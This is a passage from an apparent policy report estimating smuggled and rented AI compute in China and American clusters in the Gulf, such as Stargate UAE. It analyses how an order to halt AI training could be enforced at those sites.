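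Epoch AI averages random draws from the two estimates, with more weight on diversion, and arrives at a median of 660,000 H100e, which would be about a third of all the compute in China. The 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and its lower end is probably too high. It is above the lower end of either estimate (180,000 for diversion and 230,000 for resale) because averaging cancels out extreme draws. This assumes that the errors in the two estimates are independent, but both estimates rely partly on the same news reports and perhaps on the same chips. Epoch AI also calls it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000, which is hard to reconcile with a diversion estimate that allows for 180,000.

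### The earlier estimates

CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, it thought, they would make up about 10% of the country's training compute or 6% of its inference compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended the estimate into 2025. Epoch AI converted the figures to H100e and set them beside its own:

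| Period | Earlier median (H100e) | Epoch AI median (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
| Both years | 452,000 (ChinaTalk, building on CNAS) | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's total is 47% higher, but much of the difference comes from different assumptions about which kinds of chips were smuggled. Its chip count is only 23% higher, at 466,000 against 378,000. Epoch AI thinks that more of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s and H200s and fewer were the older A100s, and that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. The Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times' reporting both support the point about Blackwells.

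The agreement among the three groups' estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took the structure of its resale model from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged a typical seller's volume, all three estimates share the mistake.

Chinese developers' reliance on foreign chips is another reason to think that the amounts smuggled are large. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) found that only two of the 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 for which the hardware was public had been trained on Chinese chips. The others may have used Nvidia chips bought legally before the controls or rented abroad, so this is stronger evidence of demand for foreign chips than of smuggling.

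### Smuggling in 2026

Smuggling continued after the period these estimates cover, but its scale is hard to determine. C4ADS searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 diverted shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. Together, the purchases and shipments were worth less than 1% of what Company-1 spent on servers. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade because it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly.

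Chinese buyers in July were willing to pay almost any price for AI servers, according to Chen's (2026) *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*. In the autumn, US prosecutors charged a Californian with sending $300 million of AI servers to China. Taiwan had already indicted nine people over smuggled B300s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Indictments lag behind shipments by months or years, so many of the cases that surface in 2026 involve shipments from 2024 and 2025. The Shanghai rack is better evidence of recent smuggling because it left for Malaysia in late 2025 and may well have entered China in 2026.

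Legal imports of H200s gave buyers an alternative to smuggled chips, and the arrests probably scared off some middlemen. But the new US rule on renting chips abroad may push some Chinese firms back towards smugglers. If it does, compute will move from Malaysia, where Beijing has no power to enter buildings, to China.

### Unreachable and unrecorded chips

A chip is unreachable if a government could not stop it even if it knew where the chip was. A chip is unrecorded if the government could stop it but doesn't know where it is, a problem that a search can solve.

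American officials cannot turn off any of the 72 chips in the Shanghai rack, even though a newspaper has named the data centre and Chinese documents list the serial numbers. They can blacklist companies and press manufacturers to check their customers, but these measures affect future racks rather than this one. Jacobs reports in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* that Nvidia argues diverted servers tend not to last without its support, but a halt would have to take effect before they failed.

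The same rack is within Beijing's reach and in its records. A Shanghai firm had pledged it as collateral for a bank loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million), NewsBricks reports. Reuters found Chinese central bank records of up to $270 million of AI equipment that companies linked to Alice Huang had used to raise money. Much of it was listed at the same data centre, according to Business Standard. At the $69,000 a chip implied by ByteDance's Aolani plan, $270 million would buy about 3,900 Blackwells, though some of the equipment may not be Blackwells.

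The smugglers are breaking American law and hiding from American investigators, but selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China, as Epoch AI points out. Once the chips are there, their owners can register them with the central bank, borrow against them, advertise them or sell them to a public university under a written contract.

Beijing therefore probably knows about many more of these chips than Washington does, but that is still far from having a list of them. A loan register shows what a borrower pledged and a procurement record shows what a university bought, but neither has to show where the machine is now. It is unclear whether Beijing has combined such records. Owners also have some reason to be discreet with their own government, which has told companies to stop ordering Nvidia's chips. Borrowers may also be more careful about which serial numbers they record now that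 foreign journalists have used Chinese filings to trace a banned rack.

### Could a large cluster stay hidden?

Officials could enforce a full halt without knowing which chips were smuggled, because cutting the power to a data centre would shut down smuggled and legal chips alike. Only chips in buildings where the state did not know there were accelerators would escape. Undeclared chips would matter more under a partial halt that banned large training runs but let data centres keep serving customers, because a site could have far more compute than its owner had reported.

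A cluster big enough for frontier training would be difficult to hide. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the 10,000 chips at the low end of Barnett's range for a frontier run need about 12.5 megawatts before cooling. That takes an industrial grid connection, so the electricity company would know where the site was. The chips alone would cost $250 million at $25,000 each, and more on the gray market, so the owner would probably have borrowed from a lender who asked about the collateral. Builders, technicians and suppliers would know about the site too. Blackwells would be somewhat easier to hide, since they need only a little over half as much power for the same arithmetic speed, but they would still draw about 7 megawatts, much more than an ordinary warehouse uses.

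The owner could disguise the cluster's power use as a factory's or put the cluster beside a real factory. Electricity meter readings alone wouldn't reveal this, so inspectors would have to visit. Checking a few dozen suspicious sites in a province might take days. An owner with friends in the local government might get more time. A secret cluster run by part of the Chinese state would be harder to find, because the people hiding it could also control the search.

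Small clusters are much easier to miss. A cluster of 250 H100s, typical of the orders one vendor described, draws about 300 kilowatts, which a factory or university campus can absorb without anyone noticing. If all of Epoch AI's estimated 466,000 chips were in eight-chip servers, one to a building, Beijing would have to search about 58,000 buildings, compared with about 47 if each building held 10,000 chips.

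The real distribution of smuggled chips is somewhere between concentrated and scattered, and probably closer to concentrated when measured by compute. The two cases that dominate the known total involve tens of thousands of chips each, and buyers of that many chips need proper data centres. The street vendors' customers account for many more sites but much less compute.

The smuggled chips that are hardest to find are also the least useful for evading a ban on frontier training, unless their owners can link many small sites into one training run. But even a single eight-chip server would be enough to violate a ban on running existing models, and Beijing could spend months looking for the last of these servers.

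## American AI clusters in the Gulf

The approximate locations of the American AI clusters in the Gulf are widely known, including to Iran, but the police who could enter them do not take orders from Washington. Beijing, by contrast, has full authority over the smuggled chips in China, although they are hard to find.

The largest project is Stargate UAE, which OpenAI announced in May 2025 with G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank (*Introducing Stargate UAE*). The planned cluster in Abu Dhabi would draw 1 gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. It sits within the UAE-US AI Campus, a much larger site designed for up to 5 gigawatts. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, a 2026 opinion piece in The National, says everything past the first phase is still only planned.

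### Who does what at Stargate UAE

Khazna Data Centres develops the site, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). Khazna belongs to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. He is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so negotiating with Khazna is in effect negotiating with the UAE government.

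OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the cluster, and Nvidia is to supply its GB300 systems, part of the Blackwell generation, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* names OpenAI as the user and G42 as the likely owner of the chips. But Epoch AI also writes that "G42 and/or Oracle" can buy chips under the reported export agreements. If Oracle owned them, an American company would both own the chips and control access to them.

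Like OpenAI, the United Arab Emirates may come to depend on the site. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. If it does, shutting it down would interrupt services that the Emirati government itself uses.

The UAE government also controls the electricity. Two state-backed companies, Taqa and Ewec, are building a 1-gigawatt gas plant for data centres. The National attributes the country's fast construction to state-backed bodies planning the power plants, the transmission lines and much of the demand together. Abu Dhabi could also cut off the cluster's power without asking a private utility.

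So OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco answer to Washington, while G42, Khazna, the power companies and the police answer to Abu Dhabi.

### How much is running?

As of late November 2026, no public source had confirmed that any part of Stargate UAE was operating. Two 100-megawatt buildings were due to open in 2026, and they seem to have been close to opening.

The contractor ALEC reported in February that the structures were up and that mechanical and electrical work was well under way, according to Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*. In May the Emirati ambassador to Washington said that a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the country. A Khazna executive said in August that installation inside the two buildings was under way and that the company would hand over capacity to customers before the end of the year, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu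 Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). Khazna has an interest in appearing to be on schedule. Customers also have to finish installing and testing equipment after the handover, which can take a while for a cluster of this size.

Epoch AI listed the site as under construction on 23 November, with no working compute, but its latest satellite image was a year old, so the listing does not confirm that the site was still idle. Its timeline jumps from zero to 200 megawatts on 1 December 2026, a date it estimated by comparing the buildings with a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate. In November 2025 the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the Ajman one, which was due in December 2026, but were going up faster. The zero therefore means only that the estimated opening date had not arrived, and the 200 megawatts in December is also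 an estimate rather than an observation.

The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives 500 megawatts for 2026, while every other source gives 200 megawatts. Epoch AI saw no clear sign of a third building in its last image.

Epoch AI projects that the first 200 megawatts will hold about 253,000 H100e, or about 110,000 Blackwells. That alone would exceed the top of Barnett's range for training a frontier model. Epoch AI expects 1,000 megawatts and about 2.0 million H100e by January 2028, assuming that eight more buildings go up almost as fast as the first two and that later chips do more arithmetic per megawatt.

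### What the export licences require

In May 2025, the United States and the UAE agreed that the Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with deliveries timed to match Emirati investment in American technology projects (Middle East AI News, citing Bloomberg). If all were Blackwells, 500,000 chips would equal about 1.1 million H100e, well above Epoch AI's median estimate for all the compute smuggled into China through 2025. Actual approvals started much lower than this ceiling. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to buy up to 35,000 GB300 chips (Soliman 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*). Even if G42 received all 35,000, they would fill less than a third of the first two buildings.

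Epoch AI puts the share that G42 or Oracle can buy at 100,000 chips a year, which does not fit well with its projection that the cluster will grow from 253,000 H100e in December 2026 to 2.0 million thirteen months later. At that rate of purchase, each new chip would have to match about sixteen H100s. Either the companies will get many more chips than their share, or the cluster will be smaller or later than projected.

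A July 2026 rule may have removed the constraint. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration Regulations* (2026), which BIS published in the Federal Register, lets approved recipients in the UAE receive advanced chips without individual licences. They include Emirati government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies, among them OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The list of approved recipients sets no quantities. The rule covers Emirati state-owned corporations only if BIS approves them separately.

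The exemption applies only if every end user of the chips is on the list, and BIS kept its separate restrictions on dangerous uses and users. The approval still depends on the UAE's promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*.

The condition most relevant to a halt is that the approvals of G42 and Core42 lapse automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Under the rule, both will have to apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then. If G42 did become an American company, Washington would gain legal authority over the likely owner of the chips, but it wouldn't gain the building, and Sheikh Tahnoun might well still control G42. If the approval lapses, new chips will stop arriving, but the installed ones will keep running.

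Some of the conditions on China are promises between governments. Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology. G42 had started working on its reputation before then. In 2024 it signed a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft that included binding standards on export controls and cybersecurity, drawn up in consultation with the American and UAE governments. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that G42 had spent more than two years proving itself a reliable partner to American companies.

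Washington continued to raise concerns about transactions involving China after the break. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a congressional committee in February 2026 that the UAE had "worked to address" these concerns when the US raised them (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). He said the same concerns arose with most American partners, including Canada. Since November 2026, American rules have also required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

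### What G42 has promised to show

The day before Helberg testified, G42 announced its Assurance Compute Framework. It would let American officials continuously monitor where G42's regulated chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. G42 also wants to track work on the clusters cryptographically, down to individual tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

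G42 plans to run the chips under what it calls its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of rules on who may enter the rooms, who may log in, how staff are screened and what gets recorded. These rules are more than a voluntary offer, since G42 said when it received its export approval in November 2025 that they would govern the chips and had approval under Commerce Department guidelines.

The tracking system appears to be still in a pilot stage. G42 announced an "intent to develop" it, and Helberg called it a voluntary pilot. The Emirati embassy writes that "every 'token' and workload" is tracked, but it also says on the same page that G42 is still piloting the system.

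In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) treat a chip's location, the identity of its user and the purpose of its work as three separate things to verify. They rate three ways of checking location as highly effective: inspecting the site, asking the user at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips, and measuring how long a chip takes to answer trusted servers. They rate no method of checking use above medium. This would make a halt harder to verify, because Washington would already know that the chips were in Abu Dhabi but would need to know what they were doing.

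Token tracking could help with this if Americans could trust the readings, but G42 would produce them on machines it controls. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS or accredited auditors carry out such checks, although no accreditation system exists yet. They warn that even physical inspections can be staged, as prosecutors allege happened in the Supermicro case.

None of this lets Washington shut the cluster down. The framework lets American officials monitor it, but G42 could cut off the data. Officials would notice if that happened, which has some value, but they would still have to contact the government in Abu Dhabi, as they would have without the framework.

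### Microsoft, Amazon and Humain

Other American companies have operated in the Gulf for longer. Microsoft plans to spend more than $7.9 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure in the UAE from 2026 to 2029, according to *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026), a promotional article in Khaleej Times. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate's first 200 megawatts cost $7.6 billion. Microsoft could therefore build a cluster of about 200 megawatts if it spent all the money on AI chips and the buildings for them, but some will go to ordinary cloud services.

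Amazon runs cloud data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. Iran has hit three of them, which confirms that they exist, but the damage does not show how many accelerators were inside.

The main company in Saudi Arabia is state-backed Humain, which has announced data-centre plans with xAI and Amazon. If its 2025 approval covered 35,000 chips for Humain alone, they would come to nearly 80,000 H100e, about the size of ByteDance's Aolani plan in Malaysia. The approval gives little indication of when the chips will be in use.

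| Project | Operator | Announced or approved | Operating in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first two buildings | OpenAI and Oracle | 200 MW in 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Rest of Stargate UAE | OpenAI and Oracle | 800 MW, projected for January 2028 | None |
| Rest of the UAE-US AI Campus | Open; G42 was in talks with Google, Microsoft and others in 2025 | Up to 4,000 MW | None |
| Microsoft in the UAE | Microsoft | More than $7.9 billion, 2026 to 2029 | Cloud data centres, AI share unclear |
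| Amazon in the UAE and Bahrain | Amazon | Existing cloud regions | Partly disrupted since March |
| Humain in Saudi Arabia | Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300 chips | Unclear |

Almost all the gigawatts in this table are in the middle column. If a halt had been ordered in December 2026, there would have been very little American frontier training in the Gulf to stop, though there might be a great deal in 2028.

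### A halt order at Abu Dhabi

Suppose the first 200 megawatts are running and G42 owns the chips. At nine in the evening in Washington, which is six in the morning in Abu Dhabi, the US president orders American developers to stop all training and operation. The times below are again rough estimates, since nobody has tried this.

OpenAI can end its jobs from California within minutes. Before Oracle shuts anything down, OpenAI should also delete the model weights stored on the site, or destroy the keys if the weights are encrypted. Nobody in America can delete files from a storage system that is switched off.

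Oracle can then lock every account and shut down the servers remotely. If its engineers cooperate and both companies have rehearsed, the cluster could be offline before noon in Abu Dhabi. Up to this point, Washington needs the cooperation of only two American companies, which it can compel.

G42 now has about 110,000 idle chips, worth billions of dollars, in a building its subsidiary owns. To use them, it needs control of the machines, software, a model and people.

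Technicians with physical access to the servers can take control of them by resetting them and installing a new operating system, even if Oracle has changed the passwords. This might take days for a few racks and weeks for the whole cluster. Existing copies of Nvidia's drivers would probably keep working, and G42 could manage the jobs with free software.

The model is the easiest part to obtain. Even if OpenAI has wiped every copy of its weights, G42 can download an open-weight model, which anyone can run. Open-weight models are somewhat weaker than the best closed models but good enough to answer a ministry's questions. If OpenAI missed a copy, or if someone copied the weights earlier, G42 could run a frontier model that OpenAI had been ordered to shut down.

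The main constraint on training is skilled staff. Khazna runs other data centres in the UAE, so it has staff who understand power and cooling. Far fewer people can keep 110,000 chips working on one training run for months, and most of those who knew how to do it on this cluster would work for Oracle and OpenAI, under American orders. G42 might restore some inference within a week or two, but a frontier training run would more likely take it many months and might fail.

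The Emirates have strong reasons to cooperate with Washington. They depend on it for new chips, spare parts and defence against Iran, and their ambassador says the country is "all in on American tech." One man could decide the matter, because the national security adviser also controls G42. No separate owner or regulator would be likely to object if he agreed, and Washington would have no one else to appeal to if he refused.

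The length of the pause probably matters most. G42 would lose little by keeping the cluster off for a week, compared with a quarrel with Washington. Over two years, however, a very expensive asset would go out of date, and G42's government would have to do without services it had built around the site. G42 would ask for compensation or for permission to run older models, and Washington would be wise to agree on the terms beforehand. There is no public sign that the current arrangements include an emergency shutdown clause with such terms.

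US troops are stationed at Al Dhafra Air Base, near the site. The United States could not realistically use them to enforce a halt, because sending them in without Emirati consent would be an attack on an ally.

### When somebody else stops the site

An attack could also stop the cluster when Washington wants it to run. In March 2026, after the United States and Israel had struck Iran, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Reuters reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later, in September. A strike on Stargate could cause a similarly long disruption.

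Iran has made the threat explicit. In April its armed forces published a video with a map of the Stargate site, whose location near the air base had not been public. In October Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guard, warned that data centres across the region could become targets if the war resumed.

Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Emirati officials have been redesigning the project in response. Four of them said it would probably become a network of sites around the country instead of a single campus. Two people said the first phase should still go ahead as planned, with some added protection. Some facilities might go underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains. G42 said only that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review.

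The redesign would also change how a halt works. Spreading out the campus could make it less useful for large training runs, which work best with all the chips close together, but anyone trying to shut it down would have to reach more sites. The planned backup power would keep servers running through a cut in grid supply, whether Iran caused it or the Emirati government ordered it, and bunkers built to keep out drones could also keep out inspectors. Abu Dhabi could still send in its own police. The American side would rely even more on remote commands, and then on Emirati permission for any further steps.

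The host country could also shut down the cluster on its own initiative. If Iran threatened to strike unless the site closed, Abu Dhabi might decide that an American company's training run was not worth the risk of an attack. It could stop the cluster within hours by ordering Khazna to cut power to the racks, leaving OpenAI no time to move the work. OpenAI could resume from copies of the model saved elsewhere if it had other chips, but it would lose any progress made since the last off-site copy.

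## How much compute each country has beyond its domestic chokepoints

Chinese developers probably rent about a million H100e outside China, roughly a fifth to a quarter of all the compute they use. American developers seem to have a much smaller share of theirs abroad, though the Gulf projects could raise it considerably by 2028. Both figures are uncertain because cloud companies rarely identify their customers.

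### The rented share of China's compute

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese firms had access to 4.6 million H100e, including about 1 million used remotely in foreign data centres. It expected the total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million used remotely. These totals cover Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and rentals. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post article, reports the figures.

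Dividing the remote figure by the total gives a remote share of 22% in 2026 and 32% in 2027. Natixis quotes the institute's 2026 share as 23%. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, which summarizes a Deutsche Welle article, gives 24% for 2026 and 31% for 2027. Rounding probably explains the differences, since 24% of 4.6 million is 1.1 million, which a journalist could round to "about 1 million", and both 31% and 32% fit the rounded totals for 2027.

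The accounts also differ on Southeast Asia. Natixis says the region hosts about two-thirds of the rental demand, and UA.News says it has about three-quarters of the capacity. In iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026), a Portuguese version of the Deutsche Welle text, the three-quarters figure refers to the number of data centres. That version also wrongly names Alibaba as the owner of TikTok, so its wording may not be reliable. Depending on which account is right, Chinese firms rent between 670,000 and 825,000 H100e in the region.

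The institute made its forecast a month before the US licensing rule of 16 November, so its figure of 2.8 million H100e rented abroad in 2027 does not account for the rule. It also expected American designs to provide about 65% of China's compute in 2027, or 5.7 million H100e. If all the rented chips are American designs, the remaining 2.9 million or so H100e of American chips would be inside China by then, within Beijing's reach.

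### Two routes to 2.8 million

ChinaTalk published two estimates of China's compute in April 2026, and both came to about 2.8 million H100e. For the first, ChinaTalk added up every source of chips:

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
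| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

The import figure is the firmest because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. The remote access figure is the least certain. That estimate assigns a range of sizes to each known project, such as the cluster Oracle runs for ByteDance, then multiplies the result to allow for undiscovered deals. It also includes some rentals in American and European data centres.

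H100e can understate the capability of the chips inside China. Chinese firms bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e because the chip is slow at arithmetic. But the H20 has high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for inference. If China halted inference, it would therefore have more capacity to shut down at home than the table suggests.

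The other estimate starts from the work that Chinese AI systems do. ChinaTalk reckons that inference of all kinds, from chatbots to surveillance, needs 237,000 H100e running continuously. Chips that serve customers are busy only about 55% of the time, so this takes about 431,000 of them. Another 128,000 for training brings the total to about 558,000. ChinaTalk then assumes that only 20% of China's chips are in use at any moment, with the rest in reserve, in transit or not yet fully installed:

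558,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million H100e

That last step multiplies the answer by five. ChinaTalk gives a plausible range of 10% to 30% for the share in use, which would put the total anywhere from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. The two estimates were independent, but this one's range is so wide that it does little to confirm the other.

The 20% figure is also hard to reconcile with the amount of compute Chinese firms appear to rent. If they pay for a million H100e abroad, they presumably use most of it, and that alone would exceed the 558,000 that ChinaTalk estimates for all Chinese AI work. So either Chinese firms rent much less than a million H100e, or their AI systems need much more compute than ChinaTalk estimates. Higher demand seems more likely, because the evidence for large rentals includes contracts and buildings, while the demand estimate relies heavily on guesses about how much businesses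 use AI.

### Why the upper limit is 9 million

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a much wider range for the rented amount, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The lower figure is the sum of rentals that journalists and companies have reported. For the upper figure, King starts with the roughly 20 million H100e of AI chips sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out compute leaves 16 million, and subtracting the approximately 5 million that American frontier labs use leaves 11 million. King then sorts through the buyers that Epoch AI groups as "Other" and ends with about 9 million.

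The 9 million is everything on the world's rental market that the American laboratories have not taken. It could be China's share only if every bank, university and startup renting AI chips were Chinese. King thinks China's actual share is probably near 670,000.

The cost also makes 9 million H100e very unlikely. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. That is about $35,000 per H100e. At that price, 9 million H100e would cost more than $300 billion, which Chinese technology companies could hardly hide from their shareholders. One million would cost $35 billion, which several of the largest companies could plausibly commit together over the five to seven years their contracts typically last.

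King writes that renting 670,000 H100e would increase China's compute by more than 60%, which implies a starting stock of about 1.1 million. That matches Epoch AI's figures for legal imports and Chinese-made chips combined. If smuggled chips are included, the stock inside China was about 1.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, and the same rentals would add only 37%.

### The records that would settle it

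Cloud companies' billing records would narrow the range fastest, because they show how many chips each customer uses and for how long. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served firms based in China, and none would say. ChinaTalk has the least information about neoclouds, smaller companies such as Aolani that specialize in renting out AI chips. It has heard many accounts of Chinese customers asking neoclouds for capacity, but it doesn't know how many neoclouds agreed.

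Billing records show which company signed the contract, but that may be a new firm in Kuala Lumpur with no visible link to China. Finding the real customer would require matching billing records against ownership records. Delivery records from Nvidia and the server makers would show how many chips were in the data center, and electricity readings would show whether they were running.

The November rule may produce some of this information, because licence applicants would have to tell BIS about their Chinese customers. The licence requirement starts at about 760 H100s' worth of compute for Chinese firms, and BIS expects around a hundred extra applications a year. Beijing could collect similar information more directly by ordering Chinese firms to declare what they rent, and those firms would have to lie to their own government to conceal it.

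### Three buildings in Johor

The newest estimate, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (November 2026), is that remote access provides about a fifth of China's compute and a third of the compute China could use to train advanced models. That third is roughly 1.2 million H100e. In April, ChinaTalk had doubted that Chinese firms could use rented compute for large training runs at all because of network delay, though the delay matters little when one site holds the whole job.

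If Chinese firms rent 1.2 million H100e in all, a remote share of one-fifth means that China has about 6 million H100e in total. The Institute for Progress estimates a total of 4.6 million. The two estimates nearly agree on how much Chinese firms rent but differ by more than a million H100e on how much those firms have at home. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative.

According to ChinaTalk's count of Epoch AI's data, sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, that probably have Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100 equivalents between January and October 2026. If the rented pool reached 1.2 million in November, it can't have been much more than 500,000 at the start of the year. In that case, ChinaTalk's April estimate of 1 million was too high, and King's May estimate of 670,000 was closer.

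About 94% of the compute that Epoch AI tracks at such sites is in three places in Johor: DayOne's Nusajaya and Kempas data centres and Bridge's MY06. Epoch AI is more likely to notice large sites than small ones, so the true concentration is lower. Even so, most of the compute that China has beyond its own chokepoints may well be in few enough buildings for Malaysian police to visit them all in a day.

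Most of the other 6% is at an Oracle site on Batam. That capacity is far too small for the joint ByteDance and Oracle cluster, which an outside forecaster estimated at 250,000 chips. Either the cluster is much smaller than that, or Oracle rents space for it in the Johor buildings. ChinaTalk's April estimate placed the cluster in Johor.

Not all of this compute trains or runs language models. DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from a customer it describes as a global technology company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. Recommending videos also takes many accelerators.

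Several larger plans have already failed. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have roughly doubled the rented pool, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them. In early November Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials expressed concern. Before the new rule, SemiAnalysis expected Chinese cloud companies' overseas leasing to double to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029.

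### What Beijing has on its books

Chinese officials publish totals for AI compute inside the country in exaflops, or billions of billions of operations per second. The industry ministry counted 2,185 exaflops at the end of June 2026, and the national planning agency counted more than 2,450 a month later, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). Liu Wenqiang, of a Chinese industry research centre, gave 2,592 for the end of September, according to 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026).

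Reported compute grew by 265 exaflops in July but by only 142 over the next two months, so the agencies may not be counting the same things. They also don't state the numerical precision behind their figures. A chip does roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so 2,592 exaflops could mean 1.3 million H100e if measured at 8-bit precision or 2.6 million at 16-bit. Chinese statistics commonly use 16-bit figures for AI compute, so 2.6 million is more likely.

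The Institute for Progress's figures imply about 3.6 million H100e inside China in 2026, a million more than the higher reading of the official count. Smuggled chips could account for some of the difference, and Epoch AI's median estimate for those is 660,000. But the official count may also leave out small server rooms and chips still in warehouses, and it may include some smuggled chips, so the difference is not a reliable estimate of smuggling.

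Liu also counted 52 Chinese AI computing centres with more than 10,000 chips each. Officials carrying out a halt would presumably start with those centres. Many may be less powerful than their chip counts suggest, because 10,000 Huawei Ascend 910Bs are equivalent to only about 3,400 H100s.

Even the largest Chinese sites are small by American standards. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia with up to 286 megawatts for its AI computers. The campus is one of the largest AI data centres in China but has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

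### American compute abroad

American companies own far more compute abroad than American AI developers use there. US companies operated 48%, by investment value, of the 775 overseas data-centre projects in Richardson and colleagues' study, and their projects cost about four times as much on average as the others. The 48% indicates how much of this overseas investment American corporate law might reach. It would include an Amazon data centre in Frankfurt even if all its customers were German.

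American cloud companies also serve Chinese customers from abroad. They are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The Carnegie Endowment expects much of the region's capacity to go to Chinese customers who have already reserved it. At Epoch AI's estimated cost per chip for Stargate UAE, $21 billion would buy about 700,000 H100 equivalents.

The large Gulf clusters are still mostly plans. Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE will have 253,000 H100e in December 2026, about 5% of the 5 million that American frontier laboratories use by King's count. If that 5 million grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, it will reach about 23 million in January 2028. The 2.0 million projected for Stargate UAE by then would be about 9% of that. The Gulf would then be very important as a possible site for training a frontier model, but it would still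 hold a fairly small part of American compute.

We have no comparable list of sites in allied countries that hold American laboratories' chips, but we can estimate a rough ceiling on their compute there. About 10% of the computing performance in the *Trends in AI Supercomputers* dataset was outside the United States and China. Applying that share to the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 gives 2 million. Chinese firms rented perhaps 500,000 to 1 million of these. American laboratories shared the remaining 1 to 1.5 million with all other users, including European companies, Gulf governments and Japanese universities.

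This ceiling is uncertain. The dataset's 15% share for China would put 3 million H100e in the country at the end of 2025, but ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates both come to about 1.8 million. The 10% figure could be off by as much.

Billing records would be less useful for measuring American compute abroad than Chinese compute abroad. When a user in Paris queries an American model, the provider can run the query in Ireland or Virginia, and it may switch between them as prices and demand shift. A lab's inference abroad can therefore double in a day without anyone building or leasing anything. Training is easier to locate because a large run occupies one or a few clusters for months.

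### What 36,000 chips can train

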